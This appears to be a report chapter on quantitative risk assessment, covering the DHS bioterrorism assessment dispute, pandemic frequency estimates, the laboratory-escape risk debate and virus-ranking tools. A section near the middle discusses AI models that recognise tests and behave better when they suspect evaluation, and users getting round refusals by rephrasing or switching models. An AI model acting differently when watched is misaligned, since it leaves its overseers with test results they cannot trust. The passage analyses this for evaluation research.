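The assessment's main product was a chart that ranked the agents by expected deaths. Before drawing it, Battelle divided every figure by the total for all 28 agents, so that the averages added up to 1. The report explained the division but did not give the total, so readers could not calculate the expected number of deaths.

Suppose three hypothetical agents have expected deaths of 600, 300 and 100 a year, or 60%, 30% and 10% of the total risk. A new detector cuts expected deaths from each agent by two-thirds, to 200, 100 and 33. The shares stay the same, so the chart shows no improvement. If the detector works only against the first agent, the second agent's share rises from 30% to 50%, even though that agent is no more dangerous.

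DHS replied that its White House readers had asked for relative risk, and that it could easily remove the division. A relative ranking can help officials decide which agent to study first, but it cannot show whether a vaccine or a detector would save enough lives to justify its cost. That was one of the questions behind the directive's call to guide investments.

The division also affected a dispute about the mathematics. If each further attack succeeds with probability s, and a group goes on until its first failure, the expected number of successful attacks after a first success is

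1 ÷ (1 − s), counting the first.

For s = 0.9, that is 10. The formula in the assessment gave 1.25, and the one Battelle offered as a correction gave 91. In its reply to a draft of the review, DHS (2008) called the first formula a typographical error and argued that it made no difference, because the number of attacks multiplied the total risk and each agent's risk equally and so cancelled out. That is exactly true only if every agent has the same multiplier. But in the tree, the chance of repeated attacks depended on the type of group, and different groups could favour different targets and therefore different agents.

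### Why the probability of a choice should be an output

Terrorists are adaptive adversaries, meaning that they can look at the defences and change their plans, whereas a reactor valve does not become more likely to fail when engineers reinforce the pipe next to it. The committee therefore argued that the probability of a terrorist's choice should be an output of the analysis. The analyst would describe what the attackers want, what they know and what they can do, work out which option serves them best against a given set of defences, and repeat the calculation for other defences.

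In the 2006 tree these probabilities were inputs. If an agent had turned out to be far deadlier than thought, the estimated deaths would have risen, but the probability that terrorists would choose it would have stayed the same. New defences would not have changed that probability either.

A small example with invented figures shows how this can lead to a bad decision. Suppose attackers can strike target A or target B, and experts put the chances at 80% for A and 20% for B. The defender can spend the whole budget on A or split it between the two.

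| Defence | Deaths if A is attacked | Deaths if B is attacked | Expected deaths with fixed probabilities | Deaths if attackers pick the worse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 96 | 100 |
| All on A | 20 | 80 | 32 | 80 |
| Shared | 60 | 50 | 58 | 60 |

If the probabilities are fixed at 80% and 20%, spending everything on A cuts expected deaths by two-thirds, more than any other split would. But attackers who see the new defences at A can attack B instead, killing 80 people. Sharing the budget limits deaths to 60 whichever target they choose.

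The right decision depends on how many attackers switch targets. If a share q of attacks falls on B once A is defended, the expected deaths are 20 + 60q. Defending only A is better than sharing the defence between A and B if q is below about 63%. The fixed model can therefore pick the right defence, but the defender needs to know how q changes with the defence, and a single set of probabilities doesn't include that.

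The committee proposed three kinds of model that calculate the attackers' response. The first is a decision tree in which attackers choose the most damaging option. In the second, the defender invests first, the attackers respond to what they see, and the defender then limits the damage using what it has bought. The third is a game with uncertain consequences. The committee wanted DHS to estimate the risk from attacks designed to get round American defences, rather than predict what terrorists would do, and it accepted that such an estimate would err on the high side.

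Five members of the committee repeated the case in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), and added an analogy with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argued that experts using the DHS method would have given small probabilities to the choice of the World Trade Center and to the use of airliners, and that the product would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is weaker, because any detailed scenario has a tiny probability and an event tree adds up many of them. The method would have gone wrong if the total for all such attacks was too low, or if nobody had thought to include airliners, but small individual probabilities are not evidence of either problem.

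The committee also objected that the formula for turning rates into probabilities assumes a constant attack rate. It thought any attack the authorities detected, even a failed one, would change almost every probability in the tree. Analysts would then have to re-estimate the main inputs and rerun the whole assessment.

### Too much detail and too little use

The committee thought the experts should have given a single probability for each branch instead of a distribution. Suppose a branch that leads to 1,000 deaths is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 30%. The expected deaths are 200, the same as with a single probability of 20%. This also holds for a whole tree if the uncertainties at different branches are independent, so the thousands of distributions made the calculation harder without changing the average result.

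DHS answered that without the distributions, officials would have read the chart as a firm ranking. That is a fair point, but it concerns the spread of the estimates rather than their average. The average is the same either way, but only the distributions show that the figure could be 100 or 300, and that better information might reverse the order of two agents. The committee replied that the assessment did nothing useful with the distributions except average them. DHS disputed this and pointed to the curves in its results chapter, which it said were the basis of its first key finding.

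The two sides also disagreed about the disease model, which moves people between four groups: susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. Parnell and colleagues objected that it needed inputs that nobody had data for, and that its detail gave a false impression of precision. DHS said the committee had reviewed the wrong model, one described in a briefing on plans for the 2008 edition. According to DHS, the 2006 edition used this type of model for only the six contagious agents, with inputs drawn from more than 2,800 articles. If DHS was right, the objection applies to only a small part of the 2006 results.

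The committee had a stronger case about the use of the results. Officials cannot tell from a ranking of agents what to do about them. Washburn pointed out that a measure might work against every contagious disease yet look unattractive because most of those diseases rank low individually. Parnell and colleagues added that officials outside the project could not easily see its assumptions or use the software to test other scenarios and defences.

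Washburn still called the assessment "a remarkable accomplishment", given the size of the task and the time available, but did not think it met the directive's requirement for a rigorous and technically sound method. The committee agreed unanimously that the assessment needed improvement before it could support decisions.

### The department's reply

DHS found it hard to understand why the committee was so severe. The National Research Council's *Interim Report on Methodological Improvements* (2007) had been much milder, and DHS quoted that report's description of the method as "adequate but incomplete". The committee said it had changed its view after receiving the full assessment. DHS said its security records showed that the chairman had received a copy in October 2006, before the interim report came out.

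DHS said that the intelligence analysts had already allowed for terrorist behaviour. They had discussed what terrorists wanted and how they made decisions before giving their probabilities. DHS recalled that one committee member, Stephen Pollock, had agreed at a meeting in February 2007 that analysts could do this. They probably could, but only for the defences that existed when they gave their answers. In the example above, analysts might know exactly why 80% of attackers prefer A, but their estimate would still be wrong once the defender had fortified A.

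DHS's best argument was that the committee's alternative, a model in which attackers always choose the most damaging option, assumes that attackers know which option that is. DHS pointed out that even the US government, after years of work, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack. The model should therefore use the consequences that terrorists expect, and nobody had data on those. Terrorist groups also have aims that are hard to reduce to a number of deaths. In the example, q would stay low if attackers were poorly informed, and the fixed probabilities might then lead to the better decision.

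DHS also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to consult seven specialists. Five agreed that PRA and event trees were useful for assessing terrorism risk. The other two had reservations about using them alone and wanted to add other methods. These answers are good evidence that the field was divided over the committee's more sweeping remarks about PRA, but they give little support to the 2006 assessment, because the specialists were answering a general question and did not necessarily know the assessment.

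Finally, DHS had also scored the agents on several criteria in a simpler analysis, which it said confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. This suggests that most of the ranking did not depend on the details of the event tree, and it is unclear how much the extra work of modelling 17 stages added. Because the simpler analysis also ranked agents, the agreement is little evidence of how attackers would respond to a new defence.

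In public, DHS was more conciliatory, promising in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* (2008) to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in later editions of the assessment.

### Updating the probabilities

The argument continued in journals. Ezell and von Winterfeldt (2009) first replied to the committee members in *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk*. Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) then published a longer defence, *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Steven Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS.

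Ezell and von Winterfeldt argued in their 2008 note for DHS that all probabilities, whether they concern terrorists or reactors, depend on what we know now. Analysts can estimate them from present defences and intelligence, then re-estimate them whenever the defences change. In their example, protecting airliners against shoulder-fired missiles would deter some attackers, so holding the probabilities fixed would understate the value of the defence.

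This answers the objection in principle, since a separate set of probabilities for each of the two defences in the table would give the right result. In practice, someone has to supply a new set for every defence considered, and a single set for the 2006 tree needed thousands of judgements. Analysts would also need a theory of how attackers respond, which the committee had wanted in the model from the start.

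*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) went further than the committee, on which Gerald Brown had served. It argued that attackers who learn of the defender's ranking may avoid whatever is ranked highest, which would make the ranking wrong. Other attackers may treat the ranking as advice and try whatever is ranked most likely to succeed, so that even a random ranking would come true.

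Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both to 200,000 each. An analyst who knows only these probabilities expects the attackers to choose B and puts all the defences there.

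If the attackers can find out in advance whether B will work, they choose B 60% of the time and A the other 40%.

- All defences on B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives saved on average
- Defences shared: (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3) × 800,000 = 576,000 lives saved on average

Sharing is better, though only by about 7%. If the research is less informative, so that B still looks better than A whatever the attackers learn, it is better to defend only B. Brown and Cox conclude that a defender who does not know what attackers can learn should consider a range of probabilities and choose the defence with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. In the table above, that means sharing the budget.

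### Later editions

DHS continued the assessment. The 2008 edition added indirect economic losses, environmental damage and effects on agriculture, as the committee had recommended, but still reported relative risk. DHS noted with some irritation that Pollock had helped its staff improve that measure. Parnell and colleagues said the changes did not alter their judgement of the method.

Officials kept using the results after the review, but unevenly. In *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the department's more than 20 assessments of these threats had cost at least $70 million since 2004. GAO found that they had directly informed two of the department's twelve response plans and indirectly informed another seven.

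According to GAO, by 2017 officials from more than a dozen agencies and their branches were helping to review the bioterrorism assessment's inputs, and the assessment was the main basis for the research agenda at the department's biodefence laboratory. The Defense Department told GAO that it used the assessment only indirectly because its mission was different. The committee's objections probably matter least for choosing research topics, since a gap in knowledge about an agent can be worth filling even if the agent's rank is uncertain.

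### People who misuse AI

The same problem arises in any model of AI misuse that gives attackers fixed probabilities. Suppose a developer improves its model's safeguards so that the model refuses nine out of ten dangerous requests it used to answer. An event tree with fixed probabilities would show the risk from that model's users falling by 90%. But some of those users will rephrase the request, and others will switch to another model, perhaps one they can run on their own computers with the safeguards removed. The benefit depends on how many users give up, just as the benefit of defending A depended on q.

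DHS's objection also applies to AI. Many people who want to misuse AI do not know which AI model would help them most, or whether its answers are correct, and a risk model that assumes they do will exaggerate the risk. This objection may weaken over time, because a capable AI assistant could do some of the research that DHS thought terrorists could not do. Better research could raise or lower the risk. In Brown and Cox's example, attackers who can research both plans thoroughly learn 28% of the time that neither will work, and call off the attack.

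### AI models that recognise tests

With AI, the system being assessed may itself respond to the assessment. Developers test a model before release and may use the rate of bad behaviour in the tests to estimate the rate in real use. This works for valves, which behave the same whether or not they are being tested, but it may not work for a model that suspects it is in a test. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models, and said that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version had very often considered that it might be in a test.

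Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI model behaves badly 0.1% of the time when it suspects a test and 2% of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 95% of real tests and 20% of ordinary use.

- Rate in tests: 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% ≈ 0.2%
- Rate in ordinary use: 0.2 × 0.1% + 0.8 × 2% ≈ 1.6%

The tests underestimate the rate by a factor of about eight, and running more of the same tests would only make the wrong figure more precise. This error can arise even if the model is not hostile, as long as its behaviour depends on whether it suspects a test and it has that suspicion more often in tests than elsewhere. A model that suspects a test but behaves the same causes no error, so a high rate of suspicion does not by itself show that the test results are wrong.

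If developers retrain a model each time it fails a test, it may learn to behave well in general, or only in situations that resemble the test. In the second case, the measured rate falls but the real one doesn't change, much as deaths at A fall when attackers move to B.

An analyst could assume the worst, that an AI model recognises every test and looks for the weakest safeguard. As with the committee's well-informed terrorists, this assumption would give an upper limit on the risk, which is useful for designing safeguards but probably too high as an estimate. Developers can improve on it by experimenting on the AI model in ways that nobody can with a terrorist group. They can run it thousands of times, add or remove the cues that make a situation look like a test, and measure how much its behaviour changes.

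## How are natural pandemics and laboratory escapes modelled?

Natural pandemics are easier to model than terrorism because terrorists can study defences and change their plans. Natural pandemics have also happened often enough for analysts to count them. Analysts have no agreed count of pandemics that began with a laboratory accident, so they again estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps that lead to one. For one kind of influenza research, two published estimates differ by a factor of about 40 million.

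### Four centuries of epidemics

In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled a list of 476 epidemics since 1600. They merged overlapping outbreaks of the same disease and left out epidemics that were still going on, such as HIV/AIDS and COVID-19, or that vaccines or drugs had ended. For many epidemics after 1945 they could not tell how the outbreak ended, so they fitted their curve only to the 395 that occurred up to that year. Death tolls are available for 182 of these.

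They measure an epidemic by its intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. The influenza of 1918 to 1920 killed about 32 million people and had an intensity of 5.7 per thousand a year. When severe epidemics are rare, the calculation comes down to

annual rate of severe epidemics ≈ epidemics per year × P(an epidemic is that severe).

The probability comes from a fitted generalised Pareto distribution, which falls slowly as intensity rises. Among the larger epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare. Under this distribution, about 0.35% of all epidemics are at least as intense as the 1918 influenza.

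The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period, so Marani and colleagues used a separate count for each 20-year period instead of one constant rate. Their results imply about three epidemics a year around 1918 and about 0.7 a year between 2000 and 2019. Multiplying these rates by 0.35%, the probability that an epidemic reaches 1918 intensity, gives a yearly probability of 1.1% around 1918 (one in 91 years) and 0.25% between 2000 and 2019 (one in 400 years). A conventional model with a constant rate gives one in 235 years throughout.

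| Event | Average gap | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 intensity, at the recent rate | 400 years | 22% |
| 1918 intensity, if new diseases emerge three times as often | 127 years | 55% |
| COVID-19, at its measured intensity | 59 years | 82% |
| COVID-19, at eight times its measured intensity | 209 years | 38% |

The paper's headline figure, in the last row, is a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in one's lifetime. This figure assumes that a lifetime is 100 years and that lockdowns, contact tracing and quarantine prevented seven-eighths of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. For a pandemic with the death rate that countries recorded, the same method gives 82%. Anyone using these figures, which come from the original paper, should check them against the journal's later *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*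 (2023).

The method assumes that the mix of mild and severe epidemics has stayed the same since 1600. Modern vaccines could make severe epidemics rarer and air travel could make them more common, but the data stop in 1945 and reflect little of either. The data may also overstate the share of severe epidemics, because 17th-century chroniclers may have recorded the great plagues and missed small outbreaks. If so, multiplying that share by a modern count of epidemics, which misses far fewer small outbreaks, would overstate today's risk.

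A more recent estimate, in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), relies less on the past. It puts the chance of a pandemic with the death toll of COVID-19 at 2–3% a year, or one every 33 to 50 years. Madhav and colleagues used a computer model to simulate a catalogue of epidemics, allowing for how often animal viruses infect people, how travellers spread them and how well governments respond. The annual probability is the frequency of events of that size in the catalogue. They prefer this to a purely historical estimate because records of rare events are sparse, omit unreported deaths and may not reflect recent trends. They regard their result as a lower bound because it excludes several classes of disease, pathogens unknown to science, bioterrorism and laboratory accidents.

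Their 2–3% is close to the 1.7% a year implied by the 59-year gap in the table. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ, but the comparison is inexact, since one measures total deaths and the other measures deaths per year. Neither model predicts which virus will cause the next pandemic, which is what tools that score individual viruses are for.

### Why the nuclear record allows less

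Hellman had only one Cuban missile crisis to work from, whereas Marani and colleagues had 182 epidemic death tolls, and the many small epidemics helped them estimate how common large ones are. Nuclear war has no such series of small events, only near misses whose seriousness historians dispute. Death tolls are at least measurements, if rough ones, and the fitted curve held up when Marani and colleagues randomly changed every intensity by up to 50%. Epidemics on the scale of 1918 also leave many survivors to record them, so the selection effect that Baum and colleagues described for nuclear war matters much less.

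This advantage disappears for pandemics worse than any in the data. Extending the same curve implies that a pandemic ten times as intense as that of 1918 would occur about once every 2,000 years, but the record since 1600 contains little or no data to test that estimate.

### From an accident to a pandemic

*Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, and three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing. Analysts can use such records to estimate the rate of infections among laboratory workers. Because those outbreaks stayed small, analysts need another source for the chance that an infection spreads around the world.

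In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Lipsitch and Inglesby supported the pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and gave an illustrative calculation for influenza. US laboratories authorised to handle dangerous pathogens had reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. Simple influenza models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a global outbreak.

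- Infection: 4 ÷ 2,044 ≈ 0.002 per laboratory a year
- Lowest: 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001
- Highest: 0.002 × 0.6 = 0.0012

That is one pandemic in about 800 to 10,000 years of work at one laboratory. Lipsitch and Inglesby also used records from a US government institute that had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker a year. For ten such workers, the chance of a pandemic would be 0.5% to 6% a year, about fifty times higher than the first result. Few people spend all their working hours inside a containment laboratory, which would narrow the gap, but the choice of data clearly affects the result, apart from any disagreement about precautions.

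They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of about seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. These inputs give 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths, although the published range is 2 million to 1.4 billion. Multiplying the recalculated range by their rounded probabilities of 0.01% to 0.1% gives roughly 1,700 to 1.6 million expected deaths per year of work at one laboratory.

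Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons why the true risk might be lower, including better containment and vaccinated staff. They also gave reasons why it might be higher. For instance, the four infections all occurred at biosafety level 3, but the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels, so the real rate at level 3 is higher than 0.2%.

### Once in 33 billion years

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam, led some of this research. He objected in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (Fouchier, 2015) that historical averages ignored the precautions at laboratories like his own. He started from the same US records, but calculated the risk per worker instead of per laboratory and multiplied it by several reduction factors.

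- Infection: 1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0000001 per worker a year
- Spread: (0.05 to 0.6) × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0000025 to 0.00003
- Ten workers, highest: 10 × 0.0000001 × 0.00003 = 3 in 100 billion a year

Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker far less than once in 33 billion years. Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure is 40 million times that rate, and the table shows where this factor comes from.

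| Change made by Fouchier | Factor by which it lowers the estimate |
|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, of which there were none, and uses one as an upper limit instead of four | 4 |
| Counts per worker, then assumes 10 workers where the US average was 34 | 3.4 |
| Extra containment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of staff | 2.9 |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 |
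| Quarantine | 100 |
| The virus spreads less well among people | 2 |

The two changes in counting together lower the estimate by a factor of about 14. The vaccine and the drugs, whose effects Fouchier took from clinical studies, together lower it by another factor of about 14. The other four rows lower it by a further factor of 200,000. Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the benefit of the extra containment, and assumed it was at least tenfold.

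Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, called that factor of ten arbitrary, though they agreed that a risk assessment should give some credit for such precautions. They also disputed most of the other rows. Zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is consistent with a rate of up to about 0.15% a year, by the test that Barrett and colleagues applied to the years without an inadvertent nuclear war. That is not much below Lipsitch and Inglesby's original 0.2%. Many of the workers in the US records were already vaccinated or had prompt treatment, so reducing the rate again for vaccines and drugs counts part of the benefit twice. They thought a five- to eightfold reduction in the amount of virus that a vaccinated and treated worker sheds was more realistic than a 100-fold reduction.

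Fouchier also pointed out that a decade of such influenza experiments had produced no recorded infections. But only 14 laboratories were doing this work in 2017. If that many had worked for all ten years, they would have accumulated 140 laboratory-years, and no infections in that time is compatible with any rate up to about 2% per laboratory per year.

The largest problem is that several of Fouchier's reductions depend on somebody noticing the infection. A worker who does not know about an exposure takes no antiviral drugs and does not go into quarantine. *Assessing and Managing the Risks of Potential Pandemic Pathogen Research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5% to 15% of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, treatment and quarantine together can cut the chance of spread by a factor of ten at most, even if they work perfectly in the other nine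 cases, whereas Fouchier's two factors of 100 multiply to 10,000. Vaccination would still help a little in the unnoticed cases, but not nearly enough to make up the difference.

A compromise estimate might accept Fouchier's tenfold reduction for containment and allow another tenfold reduction for treatment and quarantine. The result is 0.002 × 0.1 × 0.1 × (0.05 to 0.6), or between one in a million and about one in 80,000 a year for each laboratory. That is a hundredth of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and 400,000 times Fouchier's. It may still be too low, because some accidents happen outside the laboratory that takes the precautions. Lipsitch and Inglesby point to three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff moved dangerous material out of containment, wrongly believing it was safe. According to Rozell, Fouchier did not consider these incidents relevant,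 because they caused no infections or involved other pathogens or ordinary level 3 laboratories.

Fouchier's claim that his virus would spread less well among people, if true, makes the experiments less useful as well as safer, because they were meant to show which natural viruses might start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that a quarter of the viruses from such experiments are dangerous to people. The risk then falls by three-quarters, but three out of four warnings based on the research are false.

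At a symposium in December 2014, Fouchier responded to Lipsitch's figures, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense". Rozell doubted that an independent assessment would settle the matter, but thought it could at least get the two sides to use the same units. The National Institutes of Health had hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to produce one (Ritterson and Casagrande, *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, 2017). According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the chance of a pandemic from an accident in all US research of this kind at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. If the United States does a quarter of the world's research and other countries are equally careful, the worldwide figure is 0.008% to 0.4%. These numbers are consistent with Fouchier's view that the next pandemic is more likely to come from nature, since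 Madhav and colleagues' 2–3% a year is at least five times higher, but the upper end of the accident range is still far from negligible.

### The Kansas laboratory

A similar dispute took place over the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory DHS planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas. DHS would use it to study foot-and-mouth disease, which affects cattle and pigs, and some diseases deadly to people. Congress withheld the construction money until DHS had assessed the risks and the National Research Council had reviewed the assessment.

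The first assessment, in 2010, implied a nearly 70% chance that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection outside the laboratory within 50 years. At a constant rate, that is about one escape every 42 years. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2010) found "several major shortcomings" in the assessment. The Council thought its flawed methods and assumptions had led it to understate the risks and the economic costs.

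DHS's new assessment in 2012 covered 142 events that could lead to a release, from staff mistakes to tornadoes. It put the total chance of a release at 0.11% over 50 years, or one in 46,000 a year. The estimated annual rate had fallen by a factor of about 1,100 in two years. More complete building plans may explain part of the fall, according to the National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012). The reviewers thought the plans were sound and the methods, including event trees, were much better than before, but they objected to many of the inputs. The assessment used very low rates of human error that weren't supported by published research or experience. In at least one pathway, it assumed an error rate several times lower than that of similar workers elsewhere. It also treated all events as independent.

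The total contains two errors in opposite directions. The 2012 assessment rated earthquakes and tornadoes about 20 times as likely to cause a release as the laboratory's day-to-day operations. That implies about one release from day-to-day operations in a million years, although the 2010 assessment had found human error to be the most likely cause. The reviewers thought the figures for operations were too low and the figures for natural disasters were too high, partly because the assessors had ignored how well the building would withstand earthquakes and tornadoes. Correcting only the figures for natural disasters would have made the laboratory look even safer.

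The National Research Council also warned that small biases multiply. If five inputs in a chain are each too low by a factor of ten, the result is too low by a factor of 100,000. The council called the assessment "technically inadequate in critical respects" and an insufficient basis for judging the risk, though it agreed that the country needed research of this kind. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) makes a related criticism of Fouchier, whose account of his laboratory's safety mostly concerns mechanical systems.

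The estimates in both disputes come from simple chains and event trees, not Bayesian networks. A network could include a variable for whether staff notice an infection, with arrows to treatment and quarantine. Suppose again that one infection in ten goes unnoticed, and that treatment and quarantine make the noticed ones 10,000 times less likely to spread. By Bayes' rule, 99.9% of the infections that spread would be unnoticed. Regular testing of staff would therefore reduce the risk of spread far more than a stricter quarantine.

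## Can tools that rank viruses predict which will cause a pandemic?

Officials choosing a vaccine to stockpile need to know more than how often pandemics occur. They compare particular viruses using risk-ranking tools, which score viruses and order them by their estimated chance of causing a pandemic. Nobody has shown that such a tool can identify the next pandemic virus, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) says in its public guide, *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool*, that its own tool cannot. The rankings might still be good enough for setting priorities, though there is little evidence for that either.

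### Ten elements and a sum

CDC began developing the Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT) in 2010 for influenza A viruses that circulate in animals but not in people. Specialists use it to estimate how likely a virus is to start spreading from person to person (emergence) and how much harm it would do if it did (impact). They score the virus from 1 to 10 on ten elements, each scoring only a few elements in their own field. CDC calls a score below 4 low risk, 4 to 7.9 moderate, and 8 or more high.

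Staff average the scores for each element, multiply each average by a weight and add up the results. The weights come from a survey that Trock, Burke and Cox (2015) describe in *Development of Framework for Assessing Influenza Virus Pandemic Risk*. Of 29 influenza specialists, 27 called human infections the most important element for emergence. If there are K elements, the one in place k gets the weight

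(1/K) × (1/k + 1/(k+1) + … + 1/K).

The formula averages all the sets of weights that fit the ranking. It needs only the ranking, so specialists do not have to agree whether their own field should count for 20% or 25%. But nobody fitted the weights to past pandemics.

CDC's *Influenza Risk Assessment Tool (IRAT)* (2024) gives the emergence score for an H5N1 bird flu virus from a person infected in Texas during the outbreak in American dairy cattle.

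| Element | Weight | Average score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human infections | 0.2929 | 4.75 | 1.39 |
| Transmission between laboratory animals | 0.1929 | 7.00 | 1.35 |
| Binding to human-type receptors | 0.1429 | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| Lack of immunity in the population | 0.1096 | 9.14 | 1.00 |
| Infection of animals | 0.0846 | 7.00 | 0.59 |
| Genetic changes | 0.0646 | 6.50 | 0.42 |
| Mismatch with vaccines | 0.0479 | 4.71 | 0.23 |
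| Spread among animals worldwide | 0.0336 | 6.17 | 0.21 |
| Severity of disease | 0.0211 | 6.71 | 0.14 |
| Resistance to antiviral drugs | 0.0100 | 3.40 | 0.03 |
| Total | | | 5.79 |

The same ten scores give 6.12 for impact, where disease severity has the largest weight and immunity the next largest.

The World Health Organization (WHO) based its Tool for Influenza Pandemic Risk Assessment (TIPRA), released in 2016, on IRAT. *Pandemic risk characterisation of zoonotic influenza A viruses* (Yamaji, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that TIPRA uses the same weighting formula but has only seven elements for likelihood and five for impact. The top element in each list therefore counts for more than in IRAT. Human infections make up 37% of the likelihood weights, and severity makes up 46% of the impact weights. The specialists discuss their scores by teleconference and can then revise them.

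SpillOver covers wildlife viruses other than influenza. Grange, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking the risk of animal-to-human spillover for newly discovered viruses*, asked 65 specialists to rate how strongly each of a list of factors affects the risk, from 0 to 3. The specialists also rated their own expertise, and the opinion of a self-declared master counted 16 times as much as a novice's. Each virus then gets a level from 0 to 5 on each of 31 factors, or 2.5 if the level is unknown, and

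contribution = average rating of the factor × level ÷ 3.

Livestock density has an average rating of 2.175, so a virus found where livestock are dense gets 2.175 × 5 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.6 points. The points for each factor add up to a score out of 155. Of 887 viruses, Lassa virus scored highest (91.18), followed by SARS-CoV-2, the cause of COVID-19 (87.14), and Ebola virus (87.00).

All three tools add scores where a fault tree would often multiply probabilities. A virus that can barely attach to cells in human airways is unlikely to cause a pandemic, no matter how many cows it infects, so an analyst drawing a fault tree would put receptor binding under an AND gate. But in IRAT, cutting the receptor score from 10 to 1 lowers the total by only 1.3 points. If the Texas virus became fully adapted to human receptors and nothing else changed, its emergence score would rise from 5.79 to 6.79 and stay in the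 moderate band. *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction* (Budeski and Lipsitch, 2025) raises a similar doubt about SpillOver, because several conditions have to hold at once before a virus can infect people.

SpillOver also combines the risk that a virus will infect people with the risk that it will then spread among them, and these risks can be very different. *Through an ecological lens* points out that West Nile virus infects thousands of Americans a year, but they catch it from mosquitoes and do not start epidemics by passing it to other people.

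### The right order or the right probability

A tool can rank viruses correctly without giving correct probabilities. Suppose virus A has a 2% chance of causing a pandemic in the next decade and virus B has a 0.2% chance. Scores of 6 and 5 would rank them correctly, as would 9 and 1, but neither pair shows that A is ten times as likely to cause a pandemic. As with the bioterrorism ranking, the order can show which vaccine to make first, but not whether either vaccine is worth its cost.

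IRAT scores do not convert into probabilities, and CDC does not present them as precise measurements. But *CEIRR Risk Assessment Pipeline executive reports* (2026), from a network of influenza researchers, describes IRAT and TIPRA results as quantitative estimates of the likelihood of a pandemic. The risk bands are not very informative either, since all eleven TIPRA assessments that Yamaji and colleagues report were moderate for both likelihood and impact.

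Testing the tools is hard because there has been no influenza pandemic since CDC built the first of them. CDC compared the Texas virus with fifteen others. If each of the sixteen independently had a 1% chance of causing a pandemic in a decade, the chance that none would cause one is 85%. At 5% each, the chance would still be 44%, so one decade without an influenza pandemic is weak evidence about which figure is right.

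One pandemic would not be enough to show whether the ranking is right. If one of the sixteen viruses caused it, even a random ranking would have had a one in four chance of placing that virus in the top four. Three pandemics in a row from the top four would be convincing, but influenza pandemics usually come decades apart.

### What happened to the viruses

H7N9, a bird flu virus that began infecting people in China in 2013, has the highest likelihood score of any virus in the TIPRA assessments, at 7.03. It also ranked highest of the 14 viruses reviewed in *Use of Influenza Risk Assessment Tool for Prepandemic Preparedness* (Burke and Trock, 2018). By September 2017 it had caused about 1,565 known human cases and killed roughly two in five of those people, but it did not cause a pandemic.

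We can't tell whether the high score was a false alarm, because effective action on a warning prevents the event that would have confirmed it. China began mass vaccination of poultry against H7N9 in September 2017, and there have been only sporadic human cases since 2018. The virus may never have been able to spread among people, or the vaccination may have stopped it from adapting to do so.

The score also depends heavily on missing data. In mid-April 2013, nobody had results on whether H7N9 spread between laboratory animals. Giving that element the lowest score, 1, produced a total emergence score of 5.2. A month later, early results raised the element's score to 7 and the total to 6.2, as Trock and colleagues report, though the virus had hardly changed. Burke and Trock describe a better way to handle the gap, which was to calculate the total with element scores of 1, 7 and 10 and give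 officials the whole range, from 5.2 to 7.0.

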